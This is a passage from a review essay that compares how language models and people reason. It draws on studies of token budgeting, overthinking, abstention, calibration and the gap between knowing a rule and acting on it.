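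| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

A model that could reproduce a riddle nearly word for word from its opening was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. The tempting answer for a model is apparently one that appeared often in its training text, while people are tempted by the literal reading. Fascendini and colleagues didn't test whether written reasoning would help.

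### One network for both kinds of thinking

In Stanovich's model, the algorithmic mind holds back a response from the autonomous mind. A language model has no separate process to do this, because the same network generates every token, whether in a direct answer or a chain of thought. A remark in the chain of thought such as "wait, that makes $1.20" can only make a different answer more probable.

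The network's habits therefore carry over into its reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked o1-preview, an early reasoning model, to decode messages in a simple cipher. It was 92 percent accurate when the decoded message was a likely piece of English and 47 percent accurate when it was a very unlikely one, although the decoding method was the same. Later models are much stronger, so the figures are out of date, but they show that training a model to reason doesn't necessarily remove the effects of learning to predict text.

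People may not have two separate systems either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites the psychologists Keren and Schul, who object that speed, effort and consciousness don't always go together, so a process can be fast yet deliberate. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) goes further and explains human deliberation as pattern completion by a single network. But it starts by modeling people as language models, so the resemblance between the two is an assumption of the theory, not evidence for it.

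The comparison could still hold if written reasoning performs the functions of Type 2 processing, including hypothetical thinking. Writing clearly lets a model keep track of intermediate results, but it is less obvious how much the model can do without it. A network passes its input through many layers before it produces a token, so a direct answer may already result from several steps of computation.

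Yang and colleagues had Jev play simple games against a rational opponent and found a limit to what it could do in one pass. In one game, the opponent's best action was Z whatever Jev did. Against Z, Jev would earn 83 points by choosing B and 62 by choosing C, but C earned more on average across the opponent's three actions. Jev gave C a probability of 79 percent. When the researchers stated that the opponent would play Z, Jev gave B a probability of 96 percent.

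Across all games where the best average was misleading, Jev chose correctly 33 percent of the time, and 98 percent when told the opponent's action. It was usually right when asked in a separate call what the opponent would do. When the researchers put its own prediction into the input for a second call, it chose correctly 94 percent of the time. Jev could predict the action and reason from that prediction, but seldom did both in one pass. This supports a narrower version of the System 2 comparison, in which writing down an intermediate result makes it available for the next step. The evidence comes from one model's behavior, so other networks may combine more steps internally.

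Reasoning models can also fail to act on what they know. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, asked models to choose an agent's next action and, separately, to answer factual questions about the same situation. When the reasoning model GPT-6.1 answered all the factual questions correctly, it still chose a wrong action 10.5 percent of the time. The figure was 17.2 percent for Gemma-4-31B, the most accurate system without written reasoning, though the two models also differ in other ways.

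### When more text adds little

A long chain of thought may involve nothing like cognitive decoupling, the ability to reason from a supposition. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on mathematics problems and marked each point where a model reached a possible answer. In over 90 percent of cases, the next answer was the same as the one before, and changes from a wrong answer to a right one mostly made up less than 2 percent. The text after the first answer took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked their answers more on easier problems.

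This resembles the human habit of thinking hard within one view of a problem. It also shows that a passage can read like a check without having produced the answer it supports. But at least half of the tokens came before the first answer, and a model could have considered and rejected other approaches there. Kang and colleagues' results therefore cast doubt only on the reflection that follows the first answer.

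### What decides when to think

A language model also needs something to fill the role of the reflective mind. Its goal usually comes from the user's request and the developer's instructions, and several things could determine when it thinks.

The effort setting lets a user influence how much a model thinks before answering. Choosing high effort is like an examiner telling people to think carefully, while choosing none prevents the model from deciding whether to think. An error at the lowest setting is therefore weak evidence about the model's own tendencies.

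A router is a separate program that sends some questions to a model for a direct answer and others for longer reasoning. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mentions routers that base this choice on the prompt, estimates of confidence or signals from inside the network. A router that acts only once, before the model starts, can't respond to a doubt that arises halfway through. Shim and colleagues instead trained a small model to make the choice itself. A correct direct answer earned a full bonus. The bonus for a correct reasoned answer shrank with its length, and shrank faster on problems that an earlier version of the model had usually solved.

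Developers can also train a model to have a particular character, such as a curious one that admits uncertainty. This might give it standards like those of the reflective mind, but describing a character doesn't guarantee the corresponding habits. In Weatherhead and colleagues' study, each role included a level of need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The assigned level explained 74 to 93 percent of the variation in the models' questionnaire scores, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved the reflection problems equally well in every role. Training may have deeper effects than a role in a prompt, but researchers should test those effects with problems as well as questionnaires.

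The best candidate is a set of learned habits that operate within the chain of thought. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's ability to take a reasoning step from its ability to choose when to take it. They compared reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters with the base models they were built from. They sorted the reasoning into a few types of step and, for each type, found a change to the base model's internal activity that made it take that type of step. They then let the base model write solutions. Wherever the reasoning model would have continued differently, the reasoning model's internal activity determined which type of step to trigger in the base model.

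For four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, steering only about 5 to 12 percent of the tokens recovered about 76 percent of the difference in mathematical accuracy between the base and reasoning models. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have taught these models when to use steps they could already take. This is much closer to Stanovich's distinction between disposition and ability than the contrast between direct and written answers is. In four models that had learned from another model's written solutions, however, steering recovered only 11 percent of the difference, probably because this training had taught them new kinds of step.

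### Checking and backtracking

Such habits can determine how much a model gains from further training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, given the same reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown. Players combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but after training Qwen reached about 60 percent accuracy and Llama only 30 percent.

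Before this training, Qwen was already more likely to check its results, abandon a failing approach, set subgoals and work backward from the target. To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers trained Llama on sample solutions that showed them, then gave it the same reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen. Samples with wrong answers worked as well as samples with right ones, while placeholder text of the same length didn't help. The benefit therefore came from the habits, not from extra tokens or correct solutions.

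Llama-3.1-70B is more than 20 times as large as Qwen-2.5-3B but showed all four habits less often, and backtracking remained especially uncommon. This is some evidence that the habits can vary independently of general ability, though it comes from three older models and one game.

Frequent checking isn't necessarily useful checking. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions of open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The reasoning versions corrected themselves in 21 to 55 percent of responses, compared with 3 to 15 percent for the others, and expressed doubt much more often. For each habit, the researchers calculated:

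lift = P(correct | habit present) − P(correct | habit absent)

For text models, lift was 12 percentage points for self-correction and −14 for expressing doubt. Doubt probably isn't harmful in itself, because it appears more often on hard questions. When the researchers compared repeated attempts at the same questions by one small reasoning model, doubt made almost no difference to accuracy, while attempts with self-correction were 27 points more accurate.

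Calibration, here meaning confidence that fits the strength of the reasoning, had a lift of 80 points, yet the reasoning versions showed it no more often than the others. The lift is probably inflated, because the model that labeled the responses could see the correct answers, which makes it easy to call a confident wrong answer overconfident. But it seldom labeled lucky guesses as calibrated, so it was not just marking which answers were right.

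d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, are more skeptical about self-correction. In over a million chains of thought from small Qwen and Llama models, they found a change of strategy in only about 6 percent, and these chains were usually less accurate. Nyandwi and colleagues counted any revised step, which may explain why they found self-correction more common and more useful. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told a model to reconsider answers about which it was highly uncertain, as measured by its token probabilities, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by 8.4 points. Some of this gain may come simply from having a second attempt. Still, it recalls the finding that ability helps people most when something alerts them to the need to think.

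### Abstaining and stating uncertainty

According to *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), reasoning models also often notice in their chain of thought that a question lacks necessary information, then make an assumption and answer confidently. Stanovich would call this an override failure in a person, because the person detected the problem but answered anyway. The models abstain much more readily when a two-sentence instruction permits it, and training on a single prompt, with no answer supplied, can make this their normal behavior. The instruction contains no facts about the question, so the models evidently already had the ability to abstain and weren't using it.

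More abstention isn't always better. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining earns nothing. If p is the probability of being right, answering is worthwhile when:

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. If wrong answers lose nothing, as on many leaderboards, it should always guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) therefore recommends scoring models at a range of confidence thresholds and reporting how often they abstain. Two models could each be right on 85 percent of the questions they answer, while one abstains on 5 percent of questions and the other on 40 percent.

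To follow this rule, a model needs a good estimate of p, and its stated confidence is an imperfect one. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. When four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and GPT-OSS-120B, chose whether to abstain, their choices only partly separated right answers from wrong ones. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested how models judge conflicting evidence of several kinds. On the items with the most conflict, people abstained about 98 percent of the time, and no model abstained more than 82 percent of the time. The models also abstained too often when there was enough evidence to answer. Written reasoning improved the balance between abstaining and answering in eight of the ten models, the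 best of which was Gemini 2.5, since superseded.

There is thus better evidence that these habits can be trained than that they are independent of ability. To test their independence, researchers would have to control for ability, as psychologists do in studies of people. They would need many models, including the strongest, and would have to account for how much training models from the same developer share. They would also have to test each habit on varied tasks to see whether it is stable enough to count as a disposition. Gandhi and colleagues worried that habits taught through Countdown might not carry over to other problems, and a model that abstains readily under one instruction may stop abstaining without it.

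## Whether reasoning models spend computation where it pays

If reasoning models were cognitive misers, they would stop thinking even when more thought would improve the answer. Whether to expect this depends on how developers reward them in training. A computation is worthwhile only if the improvement it brings outweighs the time and other resources it uses, and training teaches a model to limit its use of those resources only when that use lowers its reward.

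Suppose a model gets 40 percent of problems wrong when it answers at once, and each thousand tokens of reasoning halves that share. A correct answer is worth 10 points to the user, who pays the equivalent of 0.4 points per thousand tokens. The first thousand tokens add 2 points on average, the second 1, the third 0.5 and the fourth 0.25, so the user does best with 3,000. If training rewards only correct answers, every extra thousand tokens still raises the reward slightly, so the model should learn to keep reasoning past that point. If training also imposes a heavy length penalty, such as 0.8 points per thousand tokens, the model should learn to stop after 2,000, which is too early for the user and resembles miserliness.

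In practice, developers usually cap the length of a response, and a response cut off by the cap gets no reward, so training discourages length somewhat even without a length penalty. A passage that doesn't change the final answer hardly affects the reward, so training does little to remove it. A model can also learn a suitable average length without learning which problems warrant longer responses.

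### Switching methods as problems grow

Some evidence suggests that models adapt their reasoning even when they aren't penalized for using more tokens. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) gave four models 3,000 logic problems. Each problem lists trials, showing which variables were on and whether an outcome occurred. Two of the variables determine the outcome by a given rule, such as "both must be on," and the model has to find which two. It can test one pair at a time against all the trials, which takes little memory. Or it can go through the trials and eliminate the pairs each trial rules out, which requires keeping track of many pairs at once. There are three possible pairs with three variables and 120 with 16.

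The models were DeepSeek-R1, a thinking version of Qwen3-Next-80B, and a counterpart of each without the same training in reasoning. All four moved from testing pairs to elimination as the number of variables grew. Elimination helps less when the rule is that exactly one variable in the pair must be on than when both must be. If 8 of 16 variables are on in a trial and the outcome occurs, that trial alone leaves 64 possible pairs under an exactly-one rule, compared with 28 when both must be on. Under exactly-one rules, the DeepSeek models eliminated less often and the Qwen models hardly ever did. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge without a reward for saving computation.

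But the size of the problem only loosely predicted the method. The best-fitting analysis, which combined the number of pairs with the number of trials, had a pseudo R-squared of 0.16, where 0 means that the predictors don't help. Another language model classified the methods and agreed with human labels on only 86 percent of a test set, so mislabeling may explain some of the weak fit.

The shift also has simpler explanations. Worked solutions in the training text may list the pairs when there are few and cross them out when there are many, in which case the models learned this pattern without weighing how much computation each method takes. A reward for correct answers could also have favored elimination on large problems if testing dozens of pairs led to more mistakes. Hu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may reflect limits on how well a network keeps track of intermediate results.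 Changing the token budget while keeping the problems the same would help separate these explanations, because a model that takes computation into account should change its method when tokens become scarce.

### One budget for a whole exam

Allocation is easier to judge when several questions share a budget, because tokens used on one question are unavailable for the others. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics problems. The prompt showed all the questions, the points for each and the number of reasoning tokens available for the whole exam. The model could work in any order, skip questions or return to them. When it finished or ran out of tokens, the researchers asked for its answers in a separate turn that didn't count toward the budget.

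They built 50 exams of each length and reused them with different question orders and point values. Seven open models took the exams: Qwen3 in three sizes (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. To measure effort, the researchers split each chain of thought at the labels "Q1," "Q2" and so on, and counted the tokens for each question. They treated a question as attempted if it got at least 200 tokens or the model returned to it.

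| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of effort with position in the exam | −.17 | −.38 | −.48 |
| Correlation of effort with difficulty | .33 | .26 | .11 |
| Correlation of effort with point value | .00 | .04 | .11 |
| Questions attempted (five smaller models) | 80% | 61% | 40% |

The first row partly follows from working in order, since a model that starts at question 1 and runs out of tokens at question 9 has none left for the rest. Working in order is also reasonable when every question is worth the same, but in the exams behind the third row, points ranged from 1 to 15 at random, and the models still gave the points little attention. The models also chose poorly by a stricter standard. Fan and colleagues ranked the questions by points earned per token, using each model's results when it had up to 40,960 tokens for each question alone. In one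 set of ten-question exams, the questions that models attempted matched the highest-ranked ones 59 percent of the time, which is what chance would produce, and the earliest ones 76 percent of the time. Almost a third of the tokens went to questions the same model had got wrong even with the larger budget.

The models lacked some of the information they needed to allocate tokens well. They weren't given the number of tokens each question would require, and a model usually has no running count of the tokens it has used. But the point values were printed next to the questions, so missing information can't explain why the models neglected them.

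On 20-question exams, telling the five smaller models to plan their use of computation raised the share of questions they attempted from 40 to 54 percent, but did not help them prioritize better. They followed the printed order almost as closely as before, and the correlation between effort and points fell from .16 to .08. DeepSeek-V4 Pro attempted no more questions with the instruction than without it, and followed the printed order more closely.

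Fan and colleagues also tried exams in which the easiest questions earned the most marks. The two DeepSeek-V4 models, the strongest in the experiment, lost the most by rigidly following the printed order. They scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower when the hardest questions came first. The smaller models mostly scored about the same in either order, and Qwen3-32B tended to work backward through the hard-first exams.

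Finally, the researchers put each question in its own prompt with an equal share of the budget. On 20-question exams, all seven models scored higher this way, by 5 points on average. On five-question exams, they scored slightly lower. The comparison isn't quite fair, because separate prompts also remove the distraction of the other questions. A second set of exams, on predicting the output of short computer programs, had similar results, and the models worked through the questions in almost exactly the printed order (.99).

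### Planning before starting

Models may be able to judge how best to allocate computation but fail to do so once they start working on a problem. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested this by asking 20 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families, for a plan before any work began. Each model first attempted every problem once, to establish which ones it could solve and how many tokens it used. It was then shown up to about 30 problems at a time, given a budget of half the tokens it had used on them in total, and asked which it would attempt, in what order and with how many tokens each.

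A score of 0 matches tackling the problems in random order, and 1 matches perfect foresight. The plans averaged 0.10 when the only limit was the total budget, but −0.60 when each problem also had to stay within the tokens the plan gave it. The second figure exaggerates the failure, because an allocation one token too small earned nothing and the random baseline had no per-problem limits. A fairer test kept each model's choice and order of problems but gave every problem the same number of tokens. This recovered 57 percent of the difference between the two scores, so the models' estimates of what each problem needed were worse than an equal split.

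Attempting hopeless problems was not the main reason. Ten of the model configurations still scored below zero on 66 of 71 sets when they planned for problems they had already solved. Extended reasoning generally raised accuracy on the problems but didn't consistently improve the plans. It did help models recognize unanswerable questions, which they left out of their plans 47 percent of the time with extended reasoning and 26 percent without it.

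The setting also seems to matter, since at least some models can work out a good allocation in one setting and fail to do so in another. In *AllocBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 mini allocated almost optimally in a plain version of a task with reasoning switched off. They did much worse when the researchers attached tools, with reasoning still off, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed just as sharply.

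### Reasoning past a right answer

A model can also misjudge the value of thought on a single question. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish verbose overthinking, in which a model continues after reaching the right answer but keeps it, from harmful overthinking, in which it ends with a wrong one. To find out when a model first had the right answer, they cut its chain of thought after each step and made it answer immediately. The table shows accuracy for two open models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition:

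| | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The last column is an upper limit that can't be reached in practice, because stopping at the first right answer requires the answer key. It also includes lucky guesses. GPQA is multiple choice, so a model that switched at random among four options would eventually reach the right one, and its later wrong answer would count as harmful overthinking. Caldarella and colleagues reply that in their tests with images, harmful overthinking was more common when models had to write their own answers (24 percent of solved questions) than when they chose from a list (11 percent). This suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show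 how much of the gap is due to luck.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kang and colleagues, who found that the text after a model's first answer seldom changes it. But Kang and colleagues counted answers that the models gave unprompted, while Caldarella and colleagues forced an answer at every step, often before the model would have given one. At that stage, a model may favor the right answer only slightly.

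*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reduces the role of luck by sampling 16 answers at each point. It still reports substantial overthinking in six open models, including GPT-OSS-20B. Overthinking lowered accuracy by an average of 2 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems and 17 on GPQA.

Making models stop earlier isn't enough to solve the problem. Caldarella and colleagues ended the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for five steps. This cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 8.9 but lowered accuracy from 66.5 to 64.3 percent. Models also more often reached the right answer and then ended on a wrong one, so some of the reasoning that looks wasteful evidently corrects mistakes.

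In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) attribute long failures to a risk of error that rises with each step, rather than to poor stopping. They studied puzzles in which a model must track something exactly through many moves, so a single slip ruins the answer. If the chance of error starts at 2 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, a model would get through 10 steps without a mistake about 77 percent of the time, and through 30 steps about 34 percent of the time. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 78 and 34 percent of puzzles at those depths. If the risk had stayed at 2 percent, it should have solved about 55 percent of the longer ones. Training on solutions of the ideal length raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, while access to a program that did the tracking raised it to between 76 and 94 percent across 12 models.

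On such puzzles, a model that fails after a long effort may have had no better way to use its tokens, except by handing the work to a program. A long, failed chain of thought therefore doesn't prove that the model misjudged how much effort to spend. The lack of a better option doesn't explain why a model abandons a right answer to a short problem.

### Leaving a good idea too early

Researchers say a model is underthinking when it keeps switching approaches and drops ideas that would have worked. A model can underthink and overthink the same question, because it can write thousands of tokens while giving each idea too little thought.

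In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for points where a model changed direction and made it continue with its previous idea by suppressing words such as "wait" and "but." If the model then reached the right answer, they trained it to prefer that continuation to its original one. In four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this training cut the average number of tokens by 19 to 35 percent and raised accuracy by about 2 to 4 points. The models also improved on programming problems, although the training used only math problems. Since correcting the models' underthinking made their answers shorter, the fault can't have been a general tendency to use too few tokens.

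Thinking too little, in the ordinary sense, is harder to measure. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning of small models as excessive, adequate or insufficient. It labeled Phi-4-reasoning's reasoning excessive on 89 percent of a set of mathematics problems, and insufficient on 62 percent of GAIA, a set of harder tasks that often require searching for information. But the study capped answers at 4,096 tokens, and Phi-4-reasoning hit the cap on 164 of the 165 GAIA tasks, so many of the answers labeled insufficient may simply have been cut off.

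### Training models to match effort to difficulty

If models misallocate effort because training never taught them what a token is worth, a better reward should help. Some methods reward brevity in general, while others, such as Shim and colleagues' When2Think, press for it mainly on easy problems. Shim and colleagues compared several methods using models of about 1.5 billion parameters. For AIME 2024, the table counts a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts was right:

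| | Problems solved | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 46.0% | 14,195 |
| LC-R1, trained to cut redundant steps | 36.0% | 7,972 |
| AdaptThink, trained to choose whether to reason | 44.7% | 5,806 |
| ThinkPrune, trained under tightening token limits | 46.0% | 6,236 |
| When2Think | 56.0% | 10,236 |
| DeepScaleR, standard reasoning training | 58.0% | 8,473 |

LC-R1 shows that pressure for brevity can cause a model to stop too early, though ThinkPrune saved even more tokens without losing accuracy. When2Think was more accurate than the original model and used fewer tokens, which Shim and colleagues attribute to its adaptive reward. The last row makes that doubtful for hard problems, because DeepScaleR learned from the same training problems without a reward designed for efficiency and did at least as well as When2Think with fewer tokens. DeepScaleR also used far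 fewer tokens than the original model, the opposite of what we would expect from a reward that doesn't penalize token use. One possible reason is that the original model wrote so much that it often failed to finish.

The adaptive reward has a clearer effect on easy problems. On the easiest level of a standard mathematics test, When2Think used 619 tokens per answer, compared with 1,199 for the original model. It reasoned on about 20 percent of these problems and on over 70 percent of the hardest. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) likewise trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each answer by choosing no, brief or long reasoning. Its average answer became 41 percent shorter, and it mostly kept long reasoning for harder problems. Small models can therefore learn to match effort to difficulty, at least in mathematics, where a program can check the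 answers. None of these methods trains a model to divide one budget among several questions, so they may not help with an exam.

### The strongest models of 2026

Most of this evidence comes from open models that are much weaker than the leading ones. The results for stronger models mainly concern the effort setting, and they show that low effort does not always reduce the number of tokens used per solved task. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), agents used tools to complete a series of tasks. In the harder version, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort increased the average number of tasks completed from 1.25 to 4.90, while tokens per solved task hardly changed. Whenever Gemini failed, it had stopped before reaching the limit of 100 actions. Claude Sonnet 5 used more tokens per solved task at low effort (13,274) than at high effort (11,652), because the total includes tokens used on failures.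 But at high effort it used 3.5 times as many tokens per solved task as Gemini for similar results.

*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests the scientific judgment of agents that run experiments and report results as ranges. At default settings, GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the true value 94 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5's only 62 percent. The Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning effort, and not just by widening every range. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore had ability it wasn't using by default, which is the closest parallel here to a cognitive miser. But more effort doesn't always help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't show the same steep improvement, and Qwen3.8 reasoned at length and still scored low.

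Models also differ widely in how much they reason at a given effort setting. *CLASHarness* (2026) counted reasoning tokens while models operated a computer. Claude Opus 5 wrote no reasoning before 95 percent of its actions at low effort, and none before 76 percent even at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote none before about 10 percent of its actions at every setting. These counts don't show which models reason too little, because many clicks need no reasoning.

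Low effort can also be a sensible choice by the developer or user, who pays for the tokens and may accept some errors to save money. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 percent and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Whether 9 points are worth the extra tokens depends on what the answers are for. When the default is too low for the task, the result looks like miserliness, but a higher setting may correct it.

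Saving effort doesn't explain the exam results, because models used the entire budget in at least 96 percent of runs on the 20-question programming exams. They didn't overthink every question either, since they gave many of them no tokens. Together with the poor advance plans and the abandoned ideas, this suggests a separate failure in judging how useful more thinking would be compared with the alternatives. People can have this fault too, because working out how much to think is itself hard. A larger budget would let a model reach more of the exam, but it would not make the model start with the 15-point questions.

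## Whether models apply the rules they know

Someone who gets the hospital problem wrong may know too little about sampling. A large language model's pretraining text includes textbooks on probability, logic and economics, so it almost certainly explains the law of large numbers many times. Mindware gaps should therefore be rare in these models, at least for rules that textbooks cover. But the squash players also knew the rule they needed, and most didn't apply it until someone pointed it out. AI researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for the equivalent in models, where a model states the right rule, or correctly answers the questions that settle a decision, and then does something else.

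### Knowing which button to press

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) looked for this gap with a multi-armed bandit, a game named after the slot machine. The player has 50 turns and presses one of several buttons on each. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the player doesn't know. Pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far is safer, but trying the others might reveal a better one.

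The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule gives each button a value and chooses the highest:

value = average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term is large for buttons with few presses, because their true averages are still uncertain. Suppose a player has made ten presses on three buttons:

| Button | Presses | Average payout | Added for uncertainty | Value |
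|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 1.68 |
| Blue | 3 | 0.6 | 1.24 | 1.84 |
| Green | 1 | 0.1 | 2.15 | 2.25 |

The rule picks green despite its low average, because a single press is weak evidence. If green gives 0.1 again, its value falls to 1.65 and the rule switches to blue, at 1.86. A greedy player would stay with red throughout. A button that nobody has pressed has infinite value, so a player following the rule presses every button once before repeating any.

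Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from 2024, to write down the UCB rule, calculate the values and act on them. The model played 64 games. The researchers counted its calculation as correct if the right button came out highest, which happened 87 percent of the time. In those cases, the model pressed the right button only 21 percent of the time and made the greedy choice 58 percent of the time. (Elsewhere the paper gives 89 percent for correct calculations and 64 percent for greedy choices.)

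They defined the greedy choice as the button with the highest value among those already tried, so this choice could differ from the rule's choice only while some button was untried. In one response they published, the model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It gave the untried buttons infinite values and wrote that it would explore them later, but then wrote that green had the highest value and was "high enough to warrant another try."

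On Stanovich's continuum, this resembles a person who notices a conflict but still gives the intuitive answer. A simpler possible explanation is that the model misunderstood the rule. It seems to have treated an infinite value as a reason to try a button at some point, but the rule requires trying it now. A test that checks only which value is highest can't detect this misunderstanding.

The failure was also narrow. When the researchers made Gemma 2 27B try every button once at the start of ordinary games, without the UCB instructions, it did almost as well as the UCB rule. Greedy play also isn't always worse than following the rule. With 20 buttons, trying each one takes up 40 percent of a 50-turn game, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models lost less than the UCB rule did. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the shortness of the game. But a model told to follow a rule should follow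 it even when greedy play would do better.

### Gaps that come from the scoring

Some apparent gaps are measurement errors. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the conclusion in a model's reasoning with the action it took. When a program searched the free text for the conclusion, the two seemed to disagree in 26.4 percent of decisions by a Haiku model and 22.0 percent by a Flash-Lite model. When the models labeled their decision explicitly, the figures fell to 0.7 and 1.8 percent. The program had often extracted an option that the model had mentioned only to reject. This doesn't explain the bandit result, because Gemma 2 labeled its actions.

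Studies can also judge an agent's actions by an unfair standard. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that some studies compare an agent with a reference policy that uses information the agent never receives. An agent running a simulated shop could then fall short of the reference even if it acted perfectly on everything it knew.

A similar problem affects the finding that GPT-6.1 chose a wrong action in 10.5 percent of cases where it had answered every factual question correctly. Li and colleagues replayed such errors in three simulated environments and worked out their consequences. GPT-6.1's action was as good as the official answer in 34, 64 and 96 percent of the replayed errors, depending on the environment. The true gap is therefore smaller than 10.5 percent. This correction matters most for strong models, because they make few real errors.

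### When nothing calls for the rule

A model can have the knowledge a question requires but not use it because the question doesn't mention it. Nik Khah (2026) tested this in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* with a game in which one of two options gives a point each round and a source reports the results. After round 4, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result. The prompt includes an independent record of one round, which shows whether the source is lying. Two new options then appear, and the source reports that one of them won. If the source is lying, the other one gives the point.

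The models were Qwen2.5 (32 and 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. They had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. One prompt asked whether the source was lying, and a separate prompt with the same history asked which new option pays. On histories where the Qwen models correctly said the source was lying, they still chose the option it recommended more than 80 percent of the time. Llama acted on its own verdict less than half the time.

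The models could respond correctly to a liar, since they chose the right option about 99 percent of the time when the prompt stated whether the source was lying. But the second question didn't lead them to check the source first. People who have only weakly learned a rule fail in the same way.

Qwen2.5-72B identified every lying source, but it also called honest sources liars 38 percent of the time when nothing had changed and 58 percent of the time when the payouts had swapped. With equal numbers of honest and lying sources, a verdict of "lying" would be correct about two-thirds of the time. Acting on that verdict would still have been much better than trusting the source.

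Li and colleagues found a similar failure in newer models that answer without writing out any reasoning. They edited one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. Four systems, including Jev and Gemma-4-31B, answered every factual question about the edited records correctly but switched to the newly required action in only 22 to 57 percent of cases.

### Combining facts and resisting irrelevant ones

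In most real tasks, it is hard to be sure that the factual questions cover everything the decision depends on. Li and colleagues therefore built 1,200 problems in which they do. Each has a list of four rules, with the instruction to apply the first one whose condition holds, or a default action if none does. The history establishes eight facts, four of which matter to the rules. The table shows how often two models without written reasoning chose the right action:

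| What the model received | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| History only | 79.1% | 79.7% |
| History and the four irrelevant facts, listed | 75.1% | 70.5% |
| History and the four relevant facts, listed | 97.4% | 96.7% |
| History and the model's own answers about the facts | 96.8% | 95.5% |
| Facts only, without the history | 100% | 99.4% |

Both models could read the facts and apply the rules, but they often failed to do the two together. Giving them their own answers about the facts helped almost as much as giving them the correct ones, so the missing step was gathering the facts in one place. Having an ordinary program apply the rules to each model's answers worked even better, raising accuracy to 99.6 percent for Jev and 98.7 percent for Qwen3.8-27B.

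Stanovich's continuum does not cover this failure. Someone who applies a rule perfectly to a short list of facts has learned it well. If they fail when the same facts are scattered through a long story, they probably have trouble keeping everything in mind at once, a task his model assigns to the algorithmic mind. Adding the facts to the prompt is like giving such a person a notepad.

Of Jev's 251 mistakes, 103 were responses to an irrelevant fact, one that was true but that no rule mentioned. In another 125, Jev skipped the first applicable rule and used a later one that also applied. Irrelevant facts were the main problem for Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model of the same kind. Removing them raised Clef's accuracy by 33 points, to 92.4 percent, but raised Jev's by only 8 points, so the same wrong action can need different remedies in different models.

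Repetition can also be an irrelevant cue. Schmied and colleagues wrote histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times. The smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96 percent of the time, even when another had earned higher rewards. The 27-billion-parameter version did so 14 percent of the time. These cues work like the lure in a heuristics-and-biases task, although few people would choose an action just because they had often seen its name.

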